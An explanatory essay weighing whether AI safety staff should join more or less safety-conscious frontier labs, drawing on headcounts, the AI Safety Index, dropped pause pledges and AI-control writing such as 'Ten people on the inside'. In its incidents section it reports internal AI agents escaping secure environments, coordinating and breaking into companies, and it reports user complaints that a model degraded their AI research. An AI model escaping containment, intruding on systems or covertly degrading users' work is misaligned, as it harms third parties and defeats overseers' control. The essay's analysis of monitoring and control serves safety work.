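# Choosing between more and less safety-conscious frontier AI labs as a safety employee

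## What is the choice, and how did it arise?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of them employ safety staff, whose main task is to reduce severe harm from AI through research, engineering, security, testing or policy. That harm could come from people who steal or misuse a model, or from misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Estimates of the danger vary enormously, and some of the high ones come from people inside the industry. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), a post explaining the decision to join Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future.

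Someone who shares that worry and is willing to work inside a lab still has to choose one. Labs differ in safety culture, meaning how much weight their leaders, staff, budgets and decisions give to preventing severe harm when doing so takes extra time or money. The natural choice is the lab with the strongest safety culture, where a newcomer gets support but joins many colleagues who already do similar work. A less safety-conscious lab, one whose safety culture is weak compared with its rivals', may have only a handful of people on the same problems. One more person could matter a great deal there, or their work could be ignored for years. Such a lab may be ahead of its rivals in capability or behind them.

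### The labs in December 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier champions in the United States and "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the American field, with Meta and xAI behind them.

- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it, and it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets the board put a stated mission ahead of profit.
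- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. In July 2026 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, as Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported.
- Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026 and handed operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.
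- Meta, the owner of Facebook, has been recruiting from rivals with large cash offers.
- xAI makes the Grok models. Elon Musk founded it and later folded it into the rocket company SpaceX, which released Grok 4.7 in September, as Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported. It now also goes by the name SpaceXAI.
- The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), MiniMax and Alibaba. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together bring in only about $2 billion a year, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, and are raising far more than that to pay for computing power.

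Few employees at frontier AI labs work on safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Parmy Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), reports roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 at Anthropic and DeepMind. On this count, OpenAI had more safety staff than Anthropic and DeepMind combined, so the lab with the strongest safety culture may not be the one with the most safety staff. The count is rough, though, and Mentat points out that it comes without a definition of safety work. A looser or tighter definition could easily reorder the labs.

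### The kinds of safety job

How much the choice of lab matters depends first on the job.

Exportable research is safety research that a lab publishes or shares so that other labs can use it, such as a new way to train models to be honest or a method for working out what goes on inside them. A public result does roughly the same good wherever it was produced, so the choice of lab matters mainly because some labs offer stronger models, more computing power or better collaborators. But the lab decides whether to release the work. Much safety research exposes weaknesses in products, and Nolan writes that Google DeepMind made such work harder to publish in 2025 by introducing tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers.

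Implementation work, by contrast, means putting safety measures into practice on a company's own models and systems, which only that company's staff can do. At OpenAI, for example, Heidecke's job includes aligning models with what people intend, building reward systems that use written rules to steer training, and running the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. A person who does this work at Anthropic makes Claude safer but doesn't change Grok. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to do this kind of work, helping to write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, and judged the opportunity notably better there than at any other company.

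A lab's character matters less for security staff, who protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024) that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is overall. A dangerous model is just as dangerous in a thief's hands whether it was stolen from a careful lab or a careless one. The model's capability ought therefore to matter more to a security engineer than the chief executive's attitude.

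Testing falls somewhere in between. Testers check, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives its users. Other labs can readily use their methods, and independent organisations such as METR do similar work from outside. But a finding that a model is dangerous reduces risk only if somebody with the authority to delay a release acts on it.

That dependence is strongest in policy roles. Many of these centre on the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. At a lab with indifferent leaders, the person who drafts one may achieve little beyond the document itself. But a good framework can also have an effect at other companies. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create their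 own versions within the following year.

So the choice of lab matters fairly little for a researcher who will be free to publish, but it matters more for an implementation engineer or a framework author.

### How safety staff came to gather at Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led work on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 language models at OpenAI, left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed, according to the investment research group Contrary Research. 80,000 Hours counts seven OpenAI employees who left to start the company in 2021, and connects the split to differences over safety. Not all the founders were safety specialists, as Amodei's work on language models shows. But Anthropic was building large models and gave safety as its reason for existing, a combination the field had lacked, and many people who cared about safety applied to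 work there.

In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had worked on keeping control of AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, moved to Anthropic to lead alignment research, which Fortune (2024) described as "basically the same job". Whether the world benefited from his move depends on which company needed him more and which would have made better use of his work.

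Since then, staff have mostly moved toward Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the venture firm SignalFire, which found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times likelier to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was about 11 to 1. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the exit of a senior safety and policy executive in July 2026, after several former colleagues had already gone to Anthropic. The data firm Zeki tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic hired 22 of them for every one it lost in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026, and a quarter of those who had left it in the previous year went to Anthropic.

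These ratios cover technical staff in general, so they are weak evidence about safety staff. Engineers had many other reasons to move. Fortune mentions flexible working and Claude's popularity with developers, and DeepMind employees told Nolan that shares in companies that had not yet gone public were a draw. Safety specialists had all of those reasons too, and also had the labs' differences on safety to consider.

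The worry that this had gone too far became public in 2024, when the alignment researcher Mark Xu published a short post, Xu (2024), *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*. Xu argued that Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for the average safety researcher to work, which draws people there whether or not it is where they would do the most good. That could leave too few at a company like Google DeepMind, which might end up building the smartest models. Xu had heard, though only second hand, that many researchers joined Anthropic without even considering DeepMind. A year later Carlsmith called the concentration of talent at Anthropic a real concern, listing group-think and a reluctance to criticise the company among its possible downsides, and admitted to "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to it.

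### The question, stated exactly

Suppose a person could work on safety at either of two frontier AI labs, one of which has a stronger safety culture and more safety staff. Would they do more to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by joining that lab or the other one?

Pay and comfort matter here only where they change the work itself. For example, someone who burns out after eight months in a hostile office does little for safety. The choice then depends on marginal impact, the difference one additional employee makes, rather than the average contribution of existing staff. A lab with a superb safety team can gain almost nothing from its next hire.

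Let R(A) be the risk of catastrophe if the person joins lab A, R(B) the risk if they join lab B, and R(0) the risk if they take the best job available outside the labs. The good done by joining A is R(0) − R(A), which may be negative. R(0) cancels when the two labs are compared, so the better choice is the one that leaves the lower risk. Each term has to include all the effects of the choice, such as whom the rejected lab hires instead. Nobody can measure these quantities, and 80,000 Hours doubts that even the narrower question of who would otherwise fill a post can usually be modelled well enough to carry much weight. The notation still helps catch mistakes, the most common of which is comparing how good the labs are instead of how much each would change if the person joined.

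People disagree about which lab to join. Some recommend the lab with the strongest safety culture, because good colleagues and willing leaders make each person's work more effective. Others recommend the less safety-conscious lab, because its models can do as much damage as anyone's and few people there are working to prevent it. A third group recommends taking the role that suits the person best and treating the company's reputation as secondary.

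The remaining option is to join neither kind of lab. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Xu, who started the argument over which lab to join, thought the choice between a lab and an outside organisation probably mattered more than the choice between labs.

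Which choice looks right depends on a few facts about the labs. The number of safety staff a lab already has affects how much useful work is left to do. Receptiveness, the readiness of a lab's leaders to change a decision when safety staff ask, affects how much of the finished work is put into practice. These two factors can easily favor different labs, since a company that ignores its safety staff will probably have trouble keeping them. Company size complicates both. One reply to Xu objected that DeepMind is so much larger and more bureaucratic than Anthropic that influencing Anthropic might be far easier. Closeness to the frontier affects which company's models could cause a catastrophe, and therefore where a safeguard would help most.

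Joining a lab can also do harm. A safety employee can speed up the AI race by making a lab's products more useful, or give the company a good reputation it has not earned. 80,000 Hours considers the risk of making a catastrophe more likely the main reason not to work at the labs, though it thinks this risk is smaller for safety roles than for most other jobs there. Even an employee who prefers one lab to the others may think it dangerous. Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic although he believed it had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it.

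## How can an outsider tell which labs take safety more seriously?

A lab's safety culture shows most clearly when a leader has to choose between a safeguard and a launch date, but outsiders rarely see those decisions. They see what the lab publishes, how its products behave, roughly how many people work on safety and, occasionally, an accident or a broken promise.

### The AI Safety Index

The most thorough public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public material such as research papers, company policies, benchmark results and press reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (Zhipu's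 name abroad) answered. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not.

The index sorts 37 indicators into six domains. Some are close to a safety employee's concerns, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, who can stop a release, and what protection whistleblowers have. Others, such as user privacy and watermarking, have little to do with catastrophic risk. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They graded companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, and each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. On its scale, a B is worth 3.0, a C+ 2.3 and an F 0.

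| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Score | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
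| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F | F |

The scores are more reliable for grouping companies than for ranking them. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind form a leading group, Meta follows at some distance, and no other company reaches 1.0. The gaps within the leading group are small. OpenAI is only 0.27 ahead of DeepMind, and outsiders can't check whether the reviewers disagreed by more than that because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is smaller still, since its score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

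For someone worried about catastrophe, the last column matters most. It covers a company's strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of models used internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic still scores highest, but OpenAI gets the same letter grade, a D+. (The institute writes that no company exceeds C- in this domain, but the highest grade in its own table is D+.) Reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". Anthropic's higher overall score comes mainly from its governance, safety framework and disclosure.

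That last item points to the index's main weakness, which is that companies control what they disclose. The institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. It can't verify what companies report or assess what they spend on protecting model weights, which is the first thing a security engineer would want to know. It also concedes that a focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, which is what a job-seeker is trying to judge. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, so companies that don't respond lose marks. Still, Anthropic's first place doesn't depend on the information-sharing domain alone. Averaging the letter grades in the other five domains gives Anthropic about 2.4, OpenAI 2.0 and DeepMind 1.8.

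Rankings like this can change quickly. In about half a year, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Some of this movement may come from changes in method, since the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The top of the table has been steadier. An earlier scorecard, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, rated labs on their public behaviour. When 80,000 Hours revised its career guide in August 2024, Anthropic led that scorecard, followed by OpenAI and then DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025. The two rankings are not fully independent, because the institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research as part of its evidence.

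The index also goes out of date. Its evidence ends in June, so someone using it to weigh an offer in December 2026 would miss OpenAI's July reorganisation of its safety teams, the July incidents described below and Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November.

### Frameworks and broken promises

In 2023 a published safety framework set a company apart, but it is now close to standard among the large American labs, partly because laws are starting to require one. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. xAI still gets a failing overall grade from the institute, whose reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a decision about release.

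Looking at who can block a release is more informative. At OpenAI, company leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and the institute recommends removing that power. The institute could not establish which internal body at DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic gets the best grade for its framework, and the institute credits it with commitments to third-party audits but wants it to replace qualitative thresholds with measurable ones. Qualitative thresholds leave a company room to decide, under pressure, that a model has not quite reached them.

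Companies' own reports of how fully they have implemented their frameworks don't help much. In the survey, DeepMind described its framework as fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. That order doesn't match the reviewers' grades. A demanding framework may take years to finish implementing, so full implementation can simply mean that a company's framework requires little.

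The clearest evidence that a lab's safety promises may not last came in February 2026, when Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which other labs had imitated. Version 3.0 dropped the company's promises to pause, regardless of what competitors did, if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Those had been the policy's most demanding promises, since keeping them could have meant falling behind. Anyone who had chosen Anthropic over its rivals in 2025 because of the pause pledge no longer had that reason by spring 2026.

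OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, as Anthropic has, and some of the four now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios wrote in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the findings suggested the labs' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. In a comment on the Future of Life Institute's page for the index, Russell accused companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

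A reasonable argument for the change is that a lab that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, losing influence while doing little for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and DeepMind's chief executive has also expressed support. But these offers would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. No company commits to going first, and the institute points out that nobody has defined what would trigger or end a pause. Whether the February decision was a betrayal or a sensible correction depends on whether one lab's pause could have led others to pause. Either way, a company can rewrite its own framework when it chooses, which matters more for predicting what a lab will do.

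The change is also weak evidence about which lab is more careful, because Anthropic's rivals had retreated too. The change came before the index's cut-off date, so the reviewers could take it into account, and they still ranked Anthropic first.

### The November 2026 statement

The February decision came up again on November 18, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement, released a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its safety reputation to attract investors, staff and the public.

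The signatories were an unusually mixed group. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three Fields medallists, along with safety researchers and "accelerationists" who want AI built as fast as possible. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the signatures as a challenge to the gap between Anthropic's branding and its behaviour. According to Constantin, the three charges are that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while pitching it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its pause commitments in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

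The first two charges are hard to dispute factually, though Anthropic's defenders would argue over what they mean. The charge about lobbying is more contested. The index's reviewers looked for leaders whose reassuring public messages diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and the institute named DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, but not Anthropic. Combs (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* that critics think Anthropic has retreated on its promises about regulation. The index's evidence ended in June, so its reviewers and the critics could both be right about different months.

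Anthropic says it will put humanity first, according to the headline of McQue (2026), *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* This is a statement of intent, and the critics in the story expect the stock market to test it.

The signatories describe all the leading companies as racing, and single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. They don't claim it is less safe than OpenAI or xAI. One of them, Max Tegmark, founded and chairs the institute whose index ranks Anthropic first of nine companies. The two positions are consistent, because the index gives Anthropic only a C+. Some of the other signatories have related commercial interests, including a co-founder of xAI and a co-founder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The statement is a reason not to treat Anthropic's reputation as settled, but it can't help a job-seeker choose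 between Anthropic and a rival.

### Safety staff and computing power

The count of 373 safety staff at four labs is uncertain, even though a headcount looks more solid than a pledge. It comes from a Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026, in which Olson called it "a rough estimate". The lab-by-lab numbers come from Mentat's summary of the paywalled column, and according to Mentat the counting method is undisclosed.

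The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies on the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each of their safety research teams. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's restrictions. OpenAI listed its areas of work and two leaders, and Anthropic and Meta named teams.

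Headcount can identify an extreme case. xAI's two or three safety staff fit the institute's separate finding of "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. But headcount can't rank the leaders, because OpenAI has the most safety staff by Olson's count and a lower grade than Anthropic. Changes over time may be more informative than current headcount. Mentat noted that, three days after the column, reports appeared that OpenAI planned to nearly double its total staff within the year. Unless its safety teams grew at the same rate, their share of staff would fall even while they were hiring.

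Computing power is a better sign in principle, because every experiment a safety team runs uses chips that could have gone to a product, but it is harder for outsiders to see. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, and from outside this looked like one of the strongest commitments in the industry. Outsiders learned only in spring 2024, when senior members left and complained of a lack of support, that the team had reportedly not received access to it.

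### System cards, outside tests and incidents

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a safety report describing what the model can do and how the lab tested it. System cards are useful because they are specific enough to show which dangers the lab looked for and which it skipped. But the lab writes the card itself, so it can leave things out. DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to a model after the last round of safety tests, and that the summary card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. The changes may well have been harmless, but an outsider would have had no way of knowing about them.

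Outside testing has a similar limit. OpenAI and DeepMind both let independent evaluators examine models before release, but each lab decides what its own reports include. OpenAI reported that some testers may also publish separately after it reviews the text. METR did so and noted that OpenAI's redactions had not substantively changed its conclusions. Letting outside testers publish unwelcome findings under their own names is a better sign that a lab takes safety seriously than merely having outside testers.

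Tests that the labs don't control are better still. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the safeguards of four leading models to see how hard it would be to get help with weapons or hacking (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while xAI's and Google's did not. This fits poorly with the index, which places Google DeepMind among the leaders and well above xAI. The test covered only one kind of safeguard, once, but it reflects what labs do rather than what they write down. In December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that a new tracker had also found large differences in how leading models behave when they act on their own. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, did worst.

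Incidents are the most vivid sign of how seriously a lab takes safety, and one of the hardest to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal AI agents attacked Hugging Face. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described agents that had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and broken into companies. It also reported that OpenAI's agents had communicated and cooperated with one another before the attack. Members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened.

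Shortly before this, OpenAI had reassured the institute that a monitoring system read the full record of its internal coding agents' work, including their reasoning, and alerted staff to actions that conflicted with a user's intent or broke security rules. The system covered "standard internal coding agent deployments", and the title of OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face calls the attack a security incident in model evaluation, so the monitoring may not have applied. But a candidate who relied on OpenAI's account would have had little reason to expect the attack. The institute had already urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before giving it to staff widely.

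This doesn't show that Anthropic is the safer lab, because the same newsletter had reported that Anthropic's agents broke into companies too. A clean record is also weak evidence, since a lab will have nothing to report if its agents are too weak to break out or if it isn't looking for breaches. How a lab responds to a breach, such as whether it publishes a full account and lets outsiders investigate, probably reveals more about its culture than the breach does.

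### Actions that cost something

80,000 Hours advises candidates to look for credible signs of a company's plans, such as big expenditures, corporate deals and other costly investments, and to give less weight to company statements or to what employees think. It expects employees to be mostly honest, but warns that the company has selected them for believing in its decisions.

Seeing a lab take some action multiplies the odds that it is careful by p/q, where p is the probability that a careful lab would take the action and q is the probability that a careless one would. To use invented numbers, if 95% of careful labs and 80% of careless ones would publish a safety framework, seeing one moves someone who started at even odds to only about 54%. If 30% of careful labs but only 3% of careless ones would give up a large contract over safety, seeing a lab do it moves the same person to about 91%.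 The comparison holds for any action that a careless company would find too expensive to fake. Public warnings about AI are weak evidence by this measure. ABC News, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), asked what the companies stood to gain from them.

The best recent example of a costly action is Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model. It lost the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That is hard to explain as marketing, though it is evidence about military use and only indirectly about misalignment. The institute's account of what followed is uncomfortable for the company. When reporters pressed chief executive Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained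 that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

Outsiders can sometimes see that a lab has made a costly choice without knowing why. In November 2026, users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning research. Pearl (2026) reported in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the company doesn't degrade such answers when the model is running but had "limited some AI research skills in training" for Fable 5.2. Annoying paying customers is costly. The lab may have accepted that cost to slow work that could lead to self-improving AI, but a company could also make the same choice to stop rivals from using its model to catch up.

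80,000 Hours may be biased here, as its guide discloses in a footnote. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. But readers can apply the rule about costly actions without trusting 80,000 Hours, and by that rule, dropping the pause pledge counts heavily against Anthropic.

For all of these signs, the guide warns that the labs face the same commercial pressure to build more powerful AI quickly, and predicts that this will make them behave more alike. Events since 2024 mostly fit this prediction. Four labs backed away from pausing unilaterally, and Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, which had all banned military uses, gradually reversed course and sought defence partnerships. The labs still differ a good deal in what they disclose and how they govern themselves, but these differences are easier to maintain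 than a pause would be.

Anthropic's listing adds to the pressure. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a trillion-dollar public company losing allies from the safety movement that helped to create it. How the labs compare on safety today is therefore a poor guide to how they will compare three years into a job. A candidate who needs a lab to stay careful should give most weight to safeguards its leaders would find hard to undo, such as its legal structure or an outside body that can stop a release.

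## Why might a safety hire achieve more where safety staff are few?

A weak safety culture can be a reason to join a lab as well as to avoid it. A careless company has probably skipped precautions that a careful rival took years ago, and most of these need someone inside the company to take them. One competent person might change more there in a year than at Anthropic, where colleagues would have done much of that work anyway.

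### Why the first few people matter most

Safety tasks differ a great deal in value. Suppose a lab has three safety staff and thirty things worth doing. If they choose well, the three start with the most valuable tasks, and a fourth person takes the best of what remains. Once the lab has 150 safety staff, a new hire may end up rechecking a result that two teams have already checked. These diminishing returns affect even a brilliant researcher, who will find the best tasks taken if they join late.

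By Olson's rough headcount, one more hire would have increased xAI's safety staff by a third or a half, and OpenAI's by 0.5%.

Researchers elsewhere can partly make up for a lab's shortage of safety staff, because a careless lab can read the same papers as everybody else. But someone inside still has to fit a published method to the company's own models, run it on the company's computers and keep it working when the product changes. Each new published method also makes an insider more valuable, since they could put it into practice at a lab that might otherwise ignore it.

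All this assumes that the first few hires do the most good, which depends on how safety measures combine. Someone replying to Xu's *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* asked whether safety at a lab is more like an O-ring or more like Swiss cheese. In an O-ring process, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one bad part ruins everything. Three people who fix three of thirty faults at a careless lab would then achieve almost nothing, while fixing the last two faults at a lab that had already fixed 28 would help enormously. In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard has holes, but the next one catches some of what slips through. If each safeguard stops half of the dangerous events that reach it, the first stops 50 of every 100, the second 25 and the fifth about three, so early hires matter most.

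Labs probably need both "Swiss cheese" work, where each imperfect layer of protection helps, and "O-ring" work, where one weak part can make the whole system fail. Monitoring a company's own AI agents is the first kind, since a system that misses half of all misbehaviour is still worth having. Protecting model weights is closer to the second, because a thief needs only one way in. The case for joining a lab with few safety staff therefore looks better for someone who would build monitoring than for a lone security engineer. The commenter who raised the distinction added that anyone who leans toward the O-ring view might be less excited about working at any lab.

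### Ten people on the inside

The best-known account of what a tiny safety team could do is *Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies AI control, or ways to limit the damage an AI system can do even if it is misaligned. *Ten people on the inside* describes four levels of caution a company might have. At the most cautious level, the company aims for less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to defeat the safeguards. Shlegeris thinks competition makes it pretty likely that companies won't hold themselves to this. The three less cautious levels are a reasonable company in a huge rush, an unreasonable company in a rush, and a company caught up in a war for survival.

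In Shlegeris's account, the ten people work at an unreasonable company that is in a rush. Its leaders pay lip service to the risks of AI, but only these ten employees take misalignment very seriously. They have some freedom because the company, like many start-ups, lets people who want something done go ahead and do it. But they have very little political capital, and they keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

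A small safety staff can only use measures that need little computing power, because they have only a small share of the company's total, which Shlegeris sometimes imagines as 3%. These measures also can't slow other teams down, since the company will reverse any that do. Within their own team, safety staff can build systems as complicated as they like, so Shlegeris favours control methods that keep most of the complexity inside one team.

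Within those limits, the ten have the same three broad jobs as staff at a responsible company would. They can collect concrete evidence of danger, which may persuade the company to do more. They can put safeguards in place against an AI escaping or causing other serious trouble. They can also do alignment research aimed at a model that people could reasonably trust to take over some of the work. Shlegeris concludes that "ten is much better than zero" and that such a group could cut the company's risk substantially if its members were really thoughtful.

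Shlegeris also writes that if one irresponsible company has a clear lead, responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on research that the leader can import. If several companies are level and some are careless, he thinks staff at a careless one should concentrate on their own company's systems and leave research meant for everyone to people at other companies. This second scenario mostly supports joining a careless lab to do implementation work, and gives researchers who mainly publish papers little reason to join one.

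Ryan Greenblatt, whose conversations with Shlegeris shaped the post, later estimated the risk on a similar scale. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under the most careful plan and 75% under Plan E, where a company makes almost no dedicated safety effort. Plan D, the next level up from E, has a small internal team with limited computing power, much like the ten people in the post. Greenblatt wants most effort to go into advancing Plan D and the somewhat better Plan C. His estimates are one researcher's guesses. Companies at levels D and E would also differ in much more than the size of their safety teams, so moving from E to D would probably take more than ten good hires.

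### Should safety staff leave such a lab?

A reader asked whether fewer safety staff should therefore quit leading labs over poor safety policies. Shlegeris replied that most of those who had left did so because they found the place very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere, not really in protest. He usually advises such people against leaving if their company has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills.

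In the same comment, Shlegeris makes an exception for Anthropic. He believes many people there will try to put reasonable safety techniques into practice, so one more would add far less to that work. Anthropic may still be a good choice for someone who wants to do research that other companies can use. An engineer who took this advice literally might keep a job at xAI that they shouldn't move to Anthropic to do.

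Another commenter pointed out that people who quit know more about their chances than outsiders do, so their leaving may be evidence that the work was unlikely to succeed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, had the impression that only one or two people had left a leading lab in protest, and that none of them saw staying as a viable option (Hatfield-Dodds, in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*). Others in the thread put the number much higher. But why people left matters more than how many did. A departure is evidence about the lab if the lab refused every proposal the person made. If the person was miserable but still getting safeguards into use, leaving mainly shows how much they could tolerate, and a thicker-skinned successor could do well in the same job.

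### How much could the ten get done?

The 3% figure came from Greenblatt, who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate. A company might have around 1,000 researchers, so ten people would get 1% of the computing power if everyone had an equal share. Greenblatt thought they could get more because much of what they would ask for is obviously reasonable and easy to justify on several grounds, such as some monitoring of how staff use the company's models, or using those models for safety research.

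Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, also started from 1% but lowered the estimate to about 0.3%. In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah reasoned that safety teams use less computing power than the teams making models more capable, and that a company that doesn't care about misalignment will value safety researchers' work less than other researchers' work. At 3%, each of the ten would have three times the average researcher's share, and at 0.3% about a third of it.

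Hatfield-Dodds thought 3% of a lab's computing power was probably more than the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team and reportedly never delivered. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, to be used over four years. Spread evenly, that is 5% of the original amount each year, so 3% of the company's total would be a bigger grant once that total had grown by more than two-thirds. If OpenAI didn't deliver even that, it is hard to see why an indifferent lab would quietly give ten people more. The lower figures therefore look more realistic. They don't defeat the argument, though, because Shah thinks people can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

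Shah's bigger objection was that there are approximately no useful measures that bother nobody, and that outsiders badly underestimate how complicated the companies' systems are. Hatfield-Dodds agreed, saying that engineers under pressure get something just barely working and move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. Shlegeris answered that Shah was generalising too much from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly work on AI used inside the company, not on products.

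They did find some common ground. Shah could imagine the ten reviewing the actions of the company's own AI systems afterwards, so that nobody has to wait for approval. This would still inconvenience some people slightly, but the ten could combine it with analyses that the company finds useful. Another commenter suggested safety measures that improve the main product, for example by catching cases where it fails. That leaves a smaller set of measures from Shlegeris's list, which inconvenience other teams a little and give them something in return.

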